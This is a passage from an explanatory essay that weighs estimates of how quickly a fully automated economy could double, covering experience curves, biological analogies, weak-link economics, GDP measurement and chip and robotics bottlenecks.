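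MacAskill and Moorhouse get a doubling time of months from a payback calculation much like Forethought's, in which a $100,000 robot replaces $250,000 of wages a year and so pays for itself in less than six months. They regard this estimate as cautious because outside investors would put in money too. But they acknowledge that investors cannot buy robots faster than factories can make them. Once existing factories are at full capacity, the time needed to build new ones is a better guide to the doubling time.

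### Extrapolating from past eras

Hanson bases his estimate on past growth rather than on how machines would be made. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* divides two million years of estimated world output into three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, and about every 909 years once they farmed. Hanson estimates a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry. The world economy has never grown that fast, but in his model it is still moving from farming to industry.

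Growth was therefore 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and is 144 times faster under industry than under farming. Another jump of either size would reduce the doubling time from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days.

The ratios in Hanson's 2008 article imply a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Much of the difference comes from how he measures the present era, since the article starts from a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer to the world's actual growth.

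Two jumps are also too few to show how large a third would be. In the 2008 figures, the second jump was 60-fold, about a quarter the size of the first. If the third shrank by the same proportion, growth would speed up about 14-fold, and the economy would double roughly once a year. The record gives no reason to expect equal jumps rather than shrinking ones. The figures for the hunting era are highly uncertain, because researchers have to infer output from rough estimates of population.

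History weakens one objection to the fast estimates, that growth has never been nearly that fast. A farmer before the Industrial Revolution could have made the same objection to a doubling time of 15 years, which the world economy later reached.

### Falling costs

Most products become cheaper as firms make more of them, a pattern known as an experience curve. Forethought uses this pattern to estimate how much growth might accelerate. Each halving of the cost of robots and the equipment that makes them would double the growth rate.

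Forethought puts the number of times production has to double before the cost halves at three for the economy as a whole. Studies of particular industries give between one and ten doublings for chemicals and between two and ten for energy, while computer chips needed only 0.2. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one for robots but doesn't provide its data. Forethought settles on a range of one to five.

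It then estimates how far production could grow before the Earth ran out of energy for more robots. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 2×10^17 watts. 5% of this could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been made, so production could grow by a factor of a billion.

On the conservative curve, the cost halves with every five doublings of production, so it falls tenfold each time production grows by five powers of ten. Nine powers of ten would cut the cost by almost two, and a doubling time that began at one year would fall to about six days. With three doublings per halving, it would fall to about nine hours, and with one, to less than a second, which is absurd. Forethought uses the calculation only to argue that robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks before they ran short of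 energy.

Almost all of that billion-fold growth reflects how few humanoid robots exist today. But robots would be a small part of an automated economy. In Binder's fast-growing economy, robots and data centres together make up about 2% of output. Steelworks, power stations and machine tools would have to multiply too, and those industries have already been through many doublings. Forethought warns that equipment with a slower experience curve could hold back growth, but leaves such equipment out of its calculation.

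World energy use is a better measure of the size of the whole system. It is now about 2×10^13 watts, so reaching Forethought's limit of 10^16 watts would require 500-fold growth, or 2.7 powers of ten. With this measure, the same curves give much longer doubling times.

| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Starting from 100,000 robots | Starting from present energy use |
|---|---|---|
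| 5 (conservative) | 6 days | 3.5 months |
| 3 (median) | 9 hours | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 (aggressive) | Less than a second | 18 hours |

On the median curve, an economy that initially doubles in one year would take almost four years to grow 500-fold, and its doubling time would fall below two months only towards the end.

Even the longer estimates of doubling time may be too short. Experience curves track cost in money, which includes wages. American industry became far more productive between 1947 and 2017, yet according to Binder's tables, the growth rate it could reach with free labour more than halved. Many of the savings came from using fewer workers, so they wouldn't help an economy without workers. If labour were cheap and machinery scarce, engineers would look for different savings, and they might find plenty because firms have had little reason to look for them. But the existing curves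 don't measure how quickly engineers would find these savings.

Costs may fall with time as well as with production. The industries behind these curves grew over decades, while researchers were also testing new materials and designs. If some of the fall in cost came from that research, an economy that doubled every six weeks would get less improvement from each doubling. AI could speed up the research, but some tests, such as leaving a solar panel out in the weather, would still take time.

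### What living things show

Plants and animals already make complete copies of themselves from food or sunlight, some very quickly. Forethought, Shulman, and MacAskill and Moorhouse all use them as evidence of how fast machines might eventually multiply.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Source of energy |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | Less than 10 minutes | Food |
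| Cyanobacteria | A few hours to a day | Sunlight |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | About 2 days | Sunlight |
| Fruit flies | Days | Food |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Food |

Forethought gives little weight to bacteria because they may be too simple to build anything complicated. It prefers fruit flies, which have brains, and uses rats as a more cautious comparison. It bases its eventual limit of "days or weeks" on these comparisons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same range for peak growth, also based on fruit flies, but does not predict that industry will reach it.

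The flies do show that nothing in physics prevents a system with limbs, senses and a brain from copying itself within days. Shulman says they can multiply a hundredfold in a matter of weeks. If that took three weeks, their number would double about every three days.

However, the flies eat sugar and yeast that other organisms have produced, so a fair comparison with an economy would have to include those organisms. In the interview with Patel, Shulman similarly says that the equipment that gives bacteria ideal conditions may take longer to build than the bacteria take to divide.

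Duckweed and cyanobacteria avoid this problem by living on sunlight. But they grow from a few simple substances dissolved in water, while a factory needs steel, glass, copper and silicon. Binder adds that algae cannot generate electricity, hold a rigid shape or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy.

Another difficulty is that a trained AI can't be copied into a fly's brain because, as Shulman notes, the brain's connections form partly at random. Chips are harder to produce than fly brains, but each new chip can run the best existing software immediately.

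Larger and more complicated organisms also tend to multiply more slowly. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, noted that human populations grow by only about 4% a year even in very good conditions. An economy full of chip factories might multiply more like humans than flies. Shulman agreed about the trend but thought that much of it reflects the difficulty of finding food. Farmers have bred chickens that, with unlimited feed, grow far larger in six weeks than wild adults. Humans also spend years learning, which AI could skip by copying software.

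This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the chickens show only how fast a single body can grow. Growing a flock also requires hens that are old enough to lay. Copying an industry may be slow because it has to make so many different things, and neither extra food nor copied software would change that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention reasons why machines could multiply more slowly or more quickly than flies. The need for planning permission could slow machines down, but they wouldn't face predators or disease. Engineers, unlike evolution, can also plan ahead and build something expensive now because it will speed up growth later.

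### Smaller machines

Small organisms may multiply faster partly because they are small, and the same could be true of machines. If a machine and the part it cuts are both shrunk to one-fifth of their original length, width and height, each weighs 1/125 as much. A cutting tool moving at its usual speed crosses the smaller part in one-fifth of the time, so the machine produces five times as much relative to its own weight in the same time. Small objects also have more surface area relative to their weight, which Forethought says lets them absorb materials faster.

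An engineer who responded to Binder's work applied this to a machine shop that makes copies of itself. He estimates that a shop one-fifth of normal size, running day and night with short-lived equipment, would double in about five weeks. Products that small may have little use, so he suggests that a few of the shops could build larger machines while the rest keep multiplying.

The engineer says ovens and electric motors do not speed up in this way. Smaller parts also have to fit together more precisely, and the features on computer chips are already so small that they cannot shrink much further.

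Forethought expects the process to end in nanotechnology, with very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Its estimate of days or weeks refers to this stage. The machines would first multiply as insects do and then build the larger equipment an economy needs. Shulman is more hopeful than many about Eric Drexler's proposals for machines built from individual molecules, but he avoids relying on them because other researchers dispute whether the chemistry would work.

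### A limit set by energy

Binder has tried to work out how fast energy production could grow without nanotechnology. A power source cannot multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build another one. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce that much energy, largely because they are built to last about twenty-five years outdoors.

He designs a solar power system to last only one year, with very thin panels, storage for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. It would return the energy used to make it in about 10 days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in production, he gets a doubling time of 16 days. Versions with shorter lines or no storage range from 9 to 23 days. The design depends on perovskite tandem solar cells, which firms have yet to produce on a large scale.

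This is the best-supported estimate of a doubling time in weeks, but it covers only energy. In Binder's model of present-day industry, free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. The economy would still take five and a half months to double. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow a more advanced economy much, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which need long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

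## Why do most growth economists expect much slower growth?

Nearly all the estimates of a year, a few months or a few days assume that machines can do every job, but most economists' forecasts don't. An economist forecasting growth for 2040 has to allow for the chance that full automation arrives late, reaches only some industries, or never happens. Someone calculating how fast a fully automated economy would double doesn't, so the two figures can differ widely without contradicting each other. This difference in assumptions explains much, but not all, of the gap between economists and writers closer to AI.

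### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers asked several groups how AI would affect the American economy. The groups included 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the resulting working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expects GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The economy would double in 28 years at 2.5%, 35 years at 2.0% and 41 years at 1.7%.

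The median respondent in each group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030. The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Economists give this scenario a 14% chance, the Forecasting Research Institute reports in a summary of the same name. If it happened, experts expect that growth would rise to around 4% a year, which would double the economy in about 18 years. They also expect that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

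*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder calls this "a claim about technology rather than economics". The 14% figure partly supports him. But the experts forecast only 4% growth even when they assume rapid progress, and the working paper traces most of their disagreement to different beliefs about the economics. In the rapid scenario, machines surpass people at many tasks but not all, so much of the dispute is about an economy in which machines can do most of the work and people still have to do the rest.

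### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates in his much-cited paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital.

He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. MIT Sloan puts the share at about 5%, counting only tasks that AI could do profitably within ten years. If those tasks account for 5% of the economy's costs, a gain of 0.66% implies an average saving of about 13%. Firms would also invest more, so GDP would be 0.93–1.16% higher, according to a passage quoted in the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025). That adds about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

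Both inputs come from existing studies of what AI can do and how much time or money it saves. Binder objects, largely fairly, that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

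Even with better inputs, this method couldn't produce an estimate for an automated economy. It adds up savings on the goods and services people already produce, which works well when the changes are small. If AI saved 13% on every task in the economy, the same multiplication would give a one-off gain of 13%. The method leaves out machines that build more machines, which are the main reason for expecting fast growth.

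### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti have a more general reason to expect slow growth, and it applies even if AI becomes very capable. Production depends on weak links, tasks that more of other tasks cannot replace. A simple formula shows the effect:

Y = 1 / (0.9/K + 0.1/L)

Here Y is output, K is the work done by machines and L is the work done by people. All three start at 1. Machines do nine-tenths of the tasks, and only people can do the remaining tenth. If L stays at 1, increasing K raises Y as follows.

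| Machine work (K) | Output (Y) | Gain from the latest doubling of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 69% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 53% |
| 16 | 6.4 | 36% |
| 64 | 8.8 | 12% |
| Unlimited | 10 | |

With unlimited machines, 0.9/K falls to zero and output reaches 1/0.1, or 10. A tenfold rise would be enormous, but it would happen only once.

The table doesn't account for where the extra machines come from, and a real economy would have to make them out of its own output. In the earlier example, 100 machines made 80 new ones a year while 10 wore out, and full reinvestment doubled output in about a year. With the weak link, the first doubling takes 1.2 years, the second takes 1.9, and the third takes more than nine. There is no fourth, because output levels off at about nine times its starting level, where all the new machines go to replace old ones. For the first year or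 so, this economy would look much like the one without the weak link.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame. At one or above, unlimited machine work would make output unlimited, even if people still had some tasks to do. The formula above sets σ to one-half. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on many studies of how readily firms swap labour for capital. Most estimates from those studies are below one, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still.

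Jones and Tonetti use this to work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Unlimited automation of cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, raise it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

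Computers provide some evidence that computing doesn't easily replace other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably spend a growing share of their income on it. But computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell so much that businesses could use far more of it while spending a smaller share of their income on it. Future AI may not follow the same pattern, because past computers could do only a limited range of tasks.

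### What past automation shows

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Machines have been getting better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. An economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines because performance on those tasks then improves at the faster rate.

To measure this gain, they imagine that American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but people would have kept doing the rest. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. With other values of σ, the loss ranges from 57% to 134%, where a loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen.

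The calculation requires an estimate of the share of tasks machines did each year, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them over time. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the method could attribute almost all productivity growth to other causes. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and the 87% figure is only as reliable as ChatGPT's judgement of industrial history.

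Still, the reasoning is sound. Improving machines at tasks they already do brings smaller and smaller gains, so continued growth depends on machines taking over new tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. A commentary on the essay, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), expects AI to bring major changes, though total growth could look fairly ordinary for a couple of decades.

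Jones and Tonetti's projection has the same shape. If automation continues as it has historically, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. An earlier draft put the gain at 19%, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change again. They project three cases: all tasks are eventually automated, people always do 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years.

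So the slow projection depends on how quickly machines take over most tasks, not on AI failing to master the last few. The simulation starts with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, people would still do half of those tasks after 41 years, although the pace rises over time. In the version based on the computer industry, machines start by taking over 4% a year, and economic growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. But growth in that version starts at 4.2%, about twice the economy's actual rate, so it is best read as an extreme case.

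### Can freed workers do the remaining tasks?

Binder responds to the argument from weak links that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it. He expects that someone would have found a way to automate the remaining tasks by then.

In the formula above, L stays at 1, meaning nobody joins the people already doing the human tasks. Suppose a tenth of all workers do these tasks when the machines arrive, and the other nine-tenths then switch to them. L rises to 10, and the ceiling on output rises from 10 to 100.

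The table applies the same calculation to Binder's example. It shows how far output could rise if twenty equally important tasks each start with the same number of workers, and machines then do nineteen of them in unlimited amounts.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Nobody changes jobs | All freed workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No rise | 20 times |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's value) | 3.6 times | 72 times |
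| 0.5 (the formula above) | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's figure is the lowest in the right-hand column, so his arithmetic is cautious. Jones and Tonetti's calculations for software and cognitive work belong in the left-hand column because they assume that no one changes jobs. They are therefore a poor guide to the long run, when people would have time to move. But Jones and Tonetti's projection to 2075 does let workers move, so Binder's reply doesn't refute it. His answer differs mainly because he assumes that machines take over 95% of tasks at roughly the same time.

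*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes how freed workers can keep growth going after a large burst of automation. There are then more than enough people for the tasks that machines cannot do, so some people work alongside machines on tasks that either could do. An extra machine can release one of these people for the human-only tasks, so output rises in proportion to the number of machines, as it would under full automation. Once everyone has moved to the human-only tasks, labour becomes scarce again and growth slows unless machines become able to do more tasks.

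The reply therefore holds for a limited period, and only if people can switch to the remaining tasks. Many former drivers and clerks could learn to carry parts or clean equipment within weeks, but far fewer could learn to repair a chip-making machine, and they might need years of training. The remaining one task in twenty must also take up only one-twentieth of the hours people work today. If it takes up a fifth of those hours, the freed workers allow only a fivefold rise in the fixed-proportions case. Some work, such as waiting to see whether a new alloy cracks, also doesn't go faster with more people.

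An economy that doubled every year would grow twentyfold in a little over four years. Whether machines could learn the last tasks in that time depends on how skilled the robots are and which parts are hardest to make. Binder expects that they could, but the only support he gives is that an economy twenty times larger would have far more resources to put into the problem.

His argument about which tasks matter is stronger. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, looking after a confused dementia patient overnight, and playing professional sport. Of these, only wiring is part of building a factory. Their model combines all tasks into one total, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers also holds back the supply of machines. In a real economy, that shortage would limit childcare, but the number of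 factories could keep growing.

### Economists who assume full automation

When economists assume that machines can do everything, their models also give very fast growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once the last weak link disappears.

Korinek and Suh's model can produce either slow or fast growth. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks as computing improves. If there is no limit to how hard human tasks can be, people always have work left, and growth can continue at roughly the pace of the past century. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after twenty years and after five, a range they take from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In these simulations, growth becomes about ten times faster than in the ordinary case, especially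 in the five-year version, and wages collapse. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, ten times that would double output in just under four years.

A review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, finds that this result holds across many models. In the simplest one, output is

Y = A × K + B × L

where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the output of one worker. Machines and people can replace each other completely. If A stays constant, output grows exponentially. If technology improves and A rises, growth keeps accelerating, with the number of machines perhaps doubling in one year and tripling in the next.

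Trammell and Korinek also test what happens if land and other natural resources cannot grow. If these earn 5% of income, long-run growth settles at twenty times the rate of technical progress, compared with about one and a half times when workers are also scarce. Growth would still be more than ten times faster, but in this version it stops if technology stops improving. They don't say how likely full automation is, but they argue that if machines able to do all work can be built, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

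Erdil and Besiroglu do estimate the odds of explosive growth. They weigh three arguments for it against nine objections, including regulation, and judge none of the objections decisive. For one of the arguments in favor, they use figures from Bloom and colleagues (2020) to calculate that doubling research resources eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. If AI can do both research and production, an economy that doubles its machines gets this gain on top of the extra output from the machines themselves. Output then more than doubles, which funds even faster expansion. This holds even if doubling the machines would raise output by only about 60% at a fixed level of technology.

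They put the odds of explosive growth this century at roughly even, and they report a 30% estimate from Tom Davidson's 2021 study. The gap is much larger than it looks, because Davidson's figure assumes that sufficiently advanced AI already exists, while theirs includes the chance that it never arrives. They must therefore think explosive growth is more likely than not once AI can automate most work. They warn against putting much confidence in their estimate, since it applies economic models to conditions far outside any that economists have observed.

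Their threshold of 30% a year is also far above the 4% that the survey's experts forecast for rapid AI progress.

### Why GDP could grow more slowly than production

Part of this remaining gap may exist because Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold and the survey both refer to GDP, which can grow much more slowly than the physical output that Binder estimates.

Suppose people spend 20% of their income on goods made by machines and 80% on services that only people can provide. The quantity of services stays fixed while the quantity of goods doubles every year. If goods and services replace each other about as poorly as machine and human work did in the earlier formula, GDP rises by 11% in the first year, 6% in the second and 3% in the third. After five years, people have 32 times as many goods, but GDP is only 24% higher. Growth averages 4.4% a year, close to what the experts forecast for rapid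 AI progress.

Goods add less to GDP each year because their prices fall faster than their quantity rises. Their share of spending drops from 20% to 11% after one doubling and to 3% after three. Someone who already has plenty of furniture gains little from twice as much, and would rather spend the money on a nurse or a teacher. Computers' falling share of income is a real example of this.

Most respondents probably didn't have such an economy in mind. They expected more than half of adults to still be in the labour force in 2050, and they would probably have mentioned a 32-fold increase in goods if they had expected one. But the example shows that modest GDP growth doesn't rule out very fast growth in factories, weapons or robots.

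Trammell and Korinek describe a milder case, in which machines can build more machines without human labour but consumer goods still need some. If capital accounts for 30% of the cost of consumer goods and the stock of machines grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, doubling every year, then consumption grows at 21% a year and doubles every 3.3 years.

Full automation would narrow the gap between GDP and physical output, because machines could provide the services too, but it might not close it. People may keep paying humans for childcare, sport and religious services even when machines could do the job. The gap also depends on what the economy produces. GDP includes investment, so new factories and robots count towards it in the year someone builds them. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, almost all output goes into new capacity and very little into human services, so GDP would stay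 much closer to physical output. The gap would be widest in an economy that used its machines mainly to supply consumers.

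## What if machines cannot do every task or make every part?

Much of the work that people may keep for decades, such as childcare, has little to do with building factories. A missing part is a more direct problem, because a robot without a gearbox or a chip is useless however many other parts the economy can make. The estimates of about a year exclude this problem because they assume 100% closure, meaning the economy supplies all its own parts, materials and labour.

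No single machine has to reach that figure. Forethought expects the self-reproducing unit to be a large set of factories that make parts for one another's machines and can together rebuild the whole set. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls the same condition self-sufficient AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion with journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk magazine, she describes AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep multiplying even if every human died. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

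An economy without full closure can still grow quickly if it can buy what it lacks. The earlier economy of 100 machines makes 80 new ones a year while 10 wear out. If a part that only outsiders can make accounts for 5% of the value of each new machine, the owners sell four of the 80 new machines to pay for the parts. The stock then grows by 66 machines a year instead of 70, and the doubling time lengthens by less than a month.

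This works only while outside suppliers can meet the machine economy's demand. Suppose they can't expand at all, and the machine economy starts by using 1% of what they make. It uses 2% after one doubling, 64% after six, and the entire supply after about 6.6. At one doubling a year, growth would look normal for more than six and a half years and then stop. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as the supply of the part, even if the part made up a thousandth of a machine's cost.

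If the supply of a part is fixed, starting with machines that use 0.1% of it rather than 1% allows only 3.3 more doublings. Halving the amount of the part in each machine allows one more. A supply that never grows is an extreme case, because a shortage would raise the price and give firms a strong reason to find a substitute or learn to make the part themselves. Parts that are hard to replace and whose supply expands slowly could still hold back growth.

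### Advanced chips

Advanced computer chips are a serious candidate for a part that could limit growth, because every automated worker needs computing. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, fully automating chip production would require robots to mine the raw materials, transport them, build the chip factories and operate them.

A leading-edge chip factory, or fab, costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States. The fab needs machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML, makes these machines, which cost about $300 million each, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

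One reader argued in the discussion of Binder's first post on the industrial explosion that chips could be the main limit on doubling physical capital every year. The chip industry is so complex, and its lead times so long, that even a huge increase in spending might not expand it fast enough. The reader suggested that the limit might arrive at the fourth doubling rather than the first. That would happen if the machine economy started by using about 6% of a fixed supply.

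Binder, under the username djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He said firms could make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. He was describing an economy already arranged for fast growth, and treated the transition from today's economy as a separate question. He doubted that chips would be the limit during that transition either, but said he hadn't investigated it in detail.

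His own figures support the first part of his reply. If an eight-chip server costs $425,000 and does the work of about 130 people, replacing the whole American labour force of 165 million would take about ten million chips and cost $540 billion, less than 2% of the country's $34 trillion of productive capital. If the work needed ten times as much computing, the servers would cost 16% of that capital, and if it needed a hundred times as much, they would cost more than all of it.

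Ordering ahead also makes sense arithmetically. If an economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build, the economy will be eight times as large when the fab opens. Firms would therefore have to start eight times as many fabs as current demand seems to justify. If fabs would make up 1% of the economy's capital without construction delays, they might make up as much as 8% with them, most of it unfinished. This would slow growth somewhat but wouldn't stop it.

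The small share shows that the economy could afford to pay far more for chips, but paying more might not produce them sooner. Eight times as many fabs would need far more lithography machines, and ASML, which makes them, relies on specialised suppliers with their own production limits. Assembling one machine takes four or five months, and installing it in a fab takes several more.

The Samsung engineer estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, and capable humanoid robots were also available, world chip capacity would grow by 8.4–9.1% a year over the next two or three years, up from about 7% now. Capacity for the most advanced chips would grow by 16.8–18.2% a year, up from 14%.

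Testing is one reason for such a small gain. A wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips, goes through thousands of steps and can take months to finish. Engineers then look for defects, adjust the process and run more wafers. Repeating this cycle has usually taken one to two years for leading-edge chips. AI could analyse each trial much faster, but it would still need the trials. A change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and nobody can simulate all the interactions. Robots would add little inside the chip factory, since machines already do almost everything there except maintenance and repair.

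The engineer is well placed to describe how fabs work, but calls the growth estimate "ultimately a guess". The estimate also covers a period about as long as it takes to build one fab, so it is weak evidence about later years. The engineer considers robots mainly as technicians and builders of fabs, and doesn't work through the possibility that they might help more by building and staffing extra factories for ASML and its suppliers.

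The table shows how long an economy could keep doubling every year before it was using all the world's advanced chips, assuming each unit of output always needs the same number of chips.

| Share of advanced chips used at the start | Supply fixed | Supply grows 14% a year | Supply grows 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 years | 8.2 years | 8.7 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 4.1 years | 4.4 years |
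| 50% | 1.0 year | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Doubling time after that | No growth | 5.3 years | 4.2 years |

The extra growth from AI postpones the shortage by a few months at most. The starting share matters much more, and it could be high, since Cotra notes that AI companies are already straining the chipmaker TSMC's capacity. But every halving of the computing needed per worker adds a doubling. The uncertainty about how much computing matches a human brain spans four orders of magnitude, or 13 doublings, so chips could be the limit from the start or not for a very long time. Less advanced chips might also fill part of the gap. Another reader of Binder's post suggested that these would be much easier to mass-produce because they don't need ASML's most advanced machines.

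Nobody on either side has measured how quickly ASML and its suppliers could expand if they had unlimited money and capable robots. Binder's tables can't show this, and he acknowledges that a chip shortage may not be visible in them because they group chips into a larger industry. The Samsung engineer says that much of the relevant information belongs to companies with strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

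Machines might also lack knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs, and much of this isn't in any textbook. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge before it has to work without these people, because producing more chips would be so profitable. She also expects AI to get better at working out unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting. Her answer is convincing if the handover to AI is gradual, with experienced workers still there to correct mistakes. In a sudden handover, AI would have to learn by trial and error in factories where one trial can take months.

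### Can AI control robots well enough?

Closure includes labour, so robots would have to do every physical job in the supply chain. Binder argues that AGI would soon make this possible. An AI that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would have to be good at spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and controlling things in real time. He thinks an AI with these skills could also operate machinery.

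Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program each movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used similar machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers could also redesign the work, for example by attaching a tool directly to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't need to grip a handle.

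The remote manipulators are good evidence that a machine with a skilled controller can do delicate work. They are weaker evidence about speed and cost because, as Binder says, they were worth using only where a person couldn't go. His argument from remote work also has a gap, because a remote worker never has to feel whether a screw thread is about to strip. An AI could therefore master every remote job without learning to use touch.

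Robots in 2026 can do some useful tasks with simple grippers. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and grippers, after training on recordings of people operating machines remotely. Epoch AI cites Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, as an example of software making up for limited hardware. But it also finds that most humanoid robots on sale can't do much useful work, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

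Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits these robots. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains, as it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what human fingers feel, and so can't collect the data to train a robot. She also gave a common reply, that robots could use other senses, as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to cameras that see less well than human eyes.

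Lee's other objection is that robots break. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it.

The $30,000 robot in *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces $280,000 of wages a year, so it only has to last six weeks to cover its price. A $300,000 robot, close to today's price, would have to last about thirteen months. If a robot's elbow wore out every week, its owner could tolerate that if another robot could change the motor in an hour, but not if the owner had to replace the whole machine. Durability therefore affects growth less through the cost of robots than through the need for repairs, which are one more job that robots must be able to do.

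Lee expects firms to prefer cheaper, specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. Starship's delivery robots were carrying lunches around a university campus six years before the discussion, he notes, but they still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that reaching 99.99% took far longer than people could predict.

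The remaining tasks would also be scattered around the world. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could do them for millions of robots, and Lee thought not. If robots at a mine in Chile need help with 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. This is a fair objection to relying on a few thousand people, but a weaker one to Binder's suggestion that workers freed by automation could do the remaining tasks, because the miners who lost their jobs to the robots already live near the mine. Mines and factories in new places would be harder to staff.

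Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. She allows for the possibility that superintelligent AI could do without ordinary robots, for example by using tiny machines based on biology. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They therefore disagree partly about how fast AI could invent new technology.

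### How fast could robot production grow?

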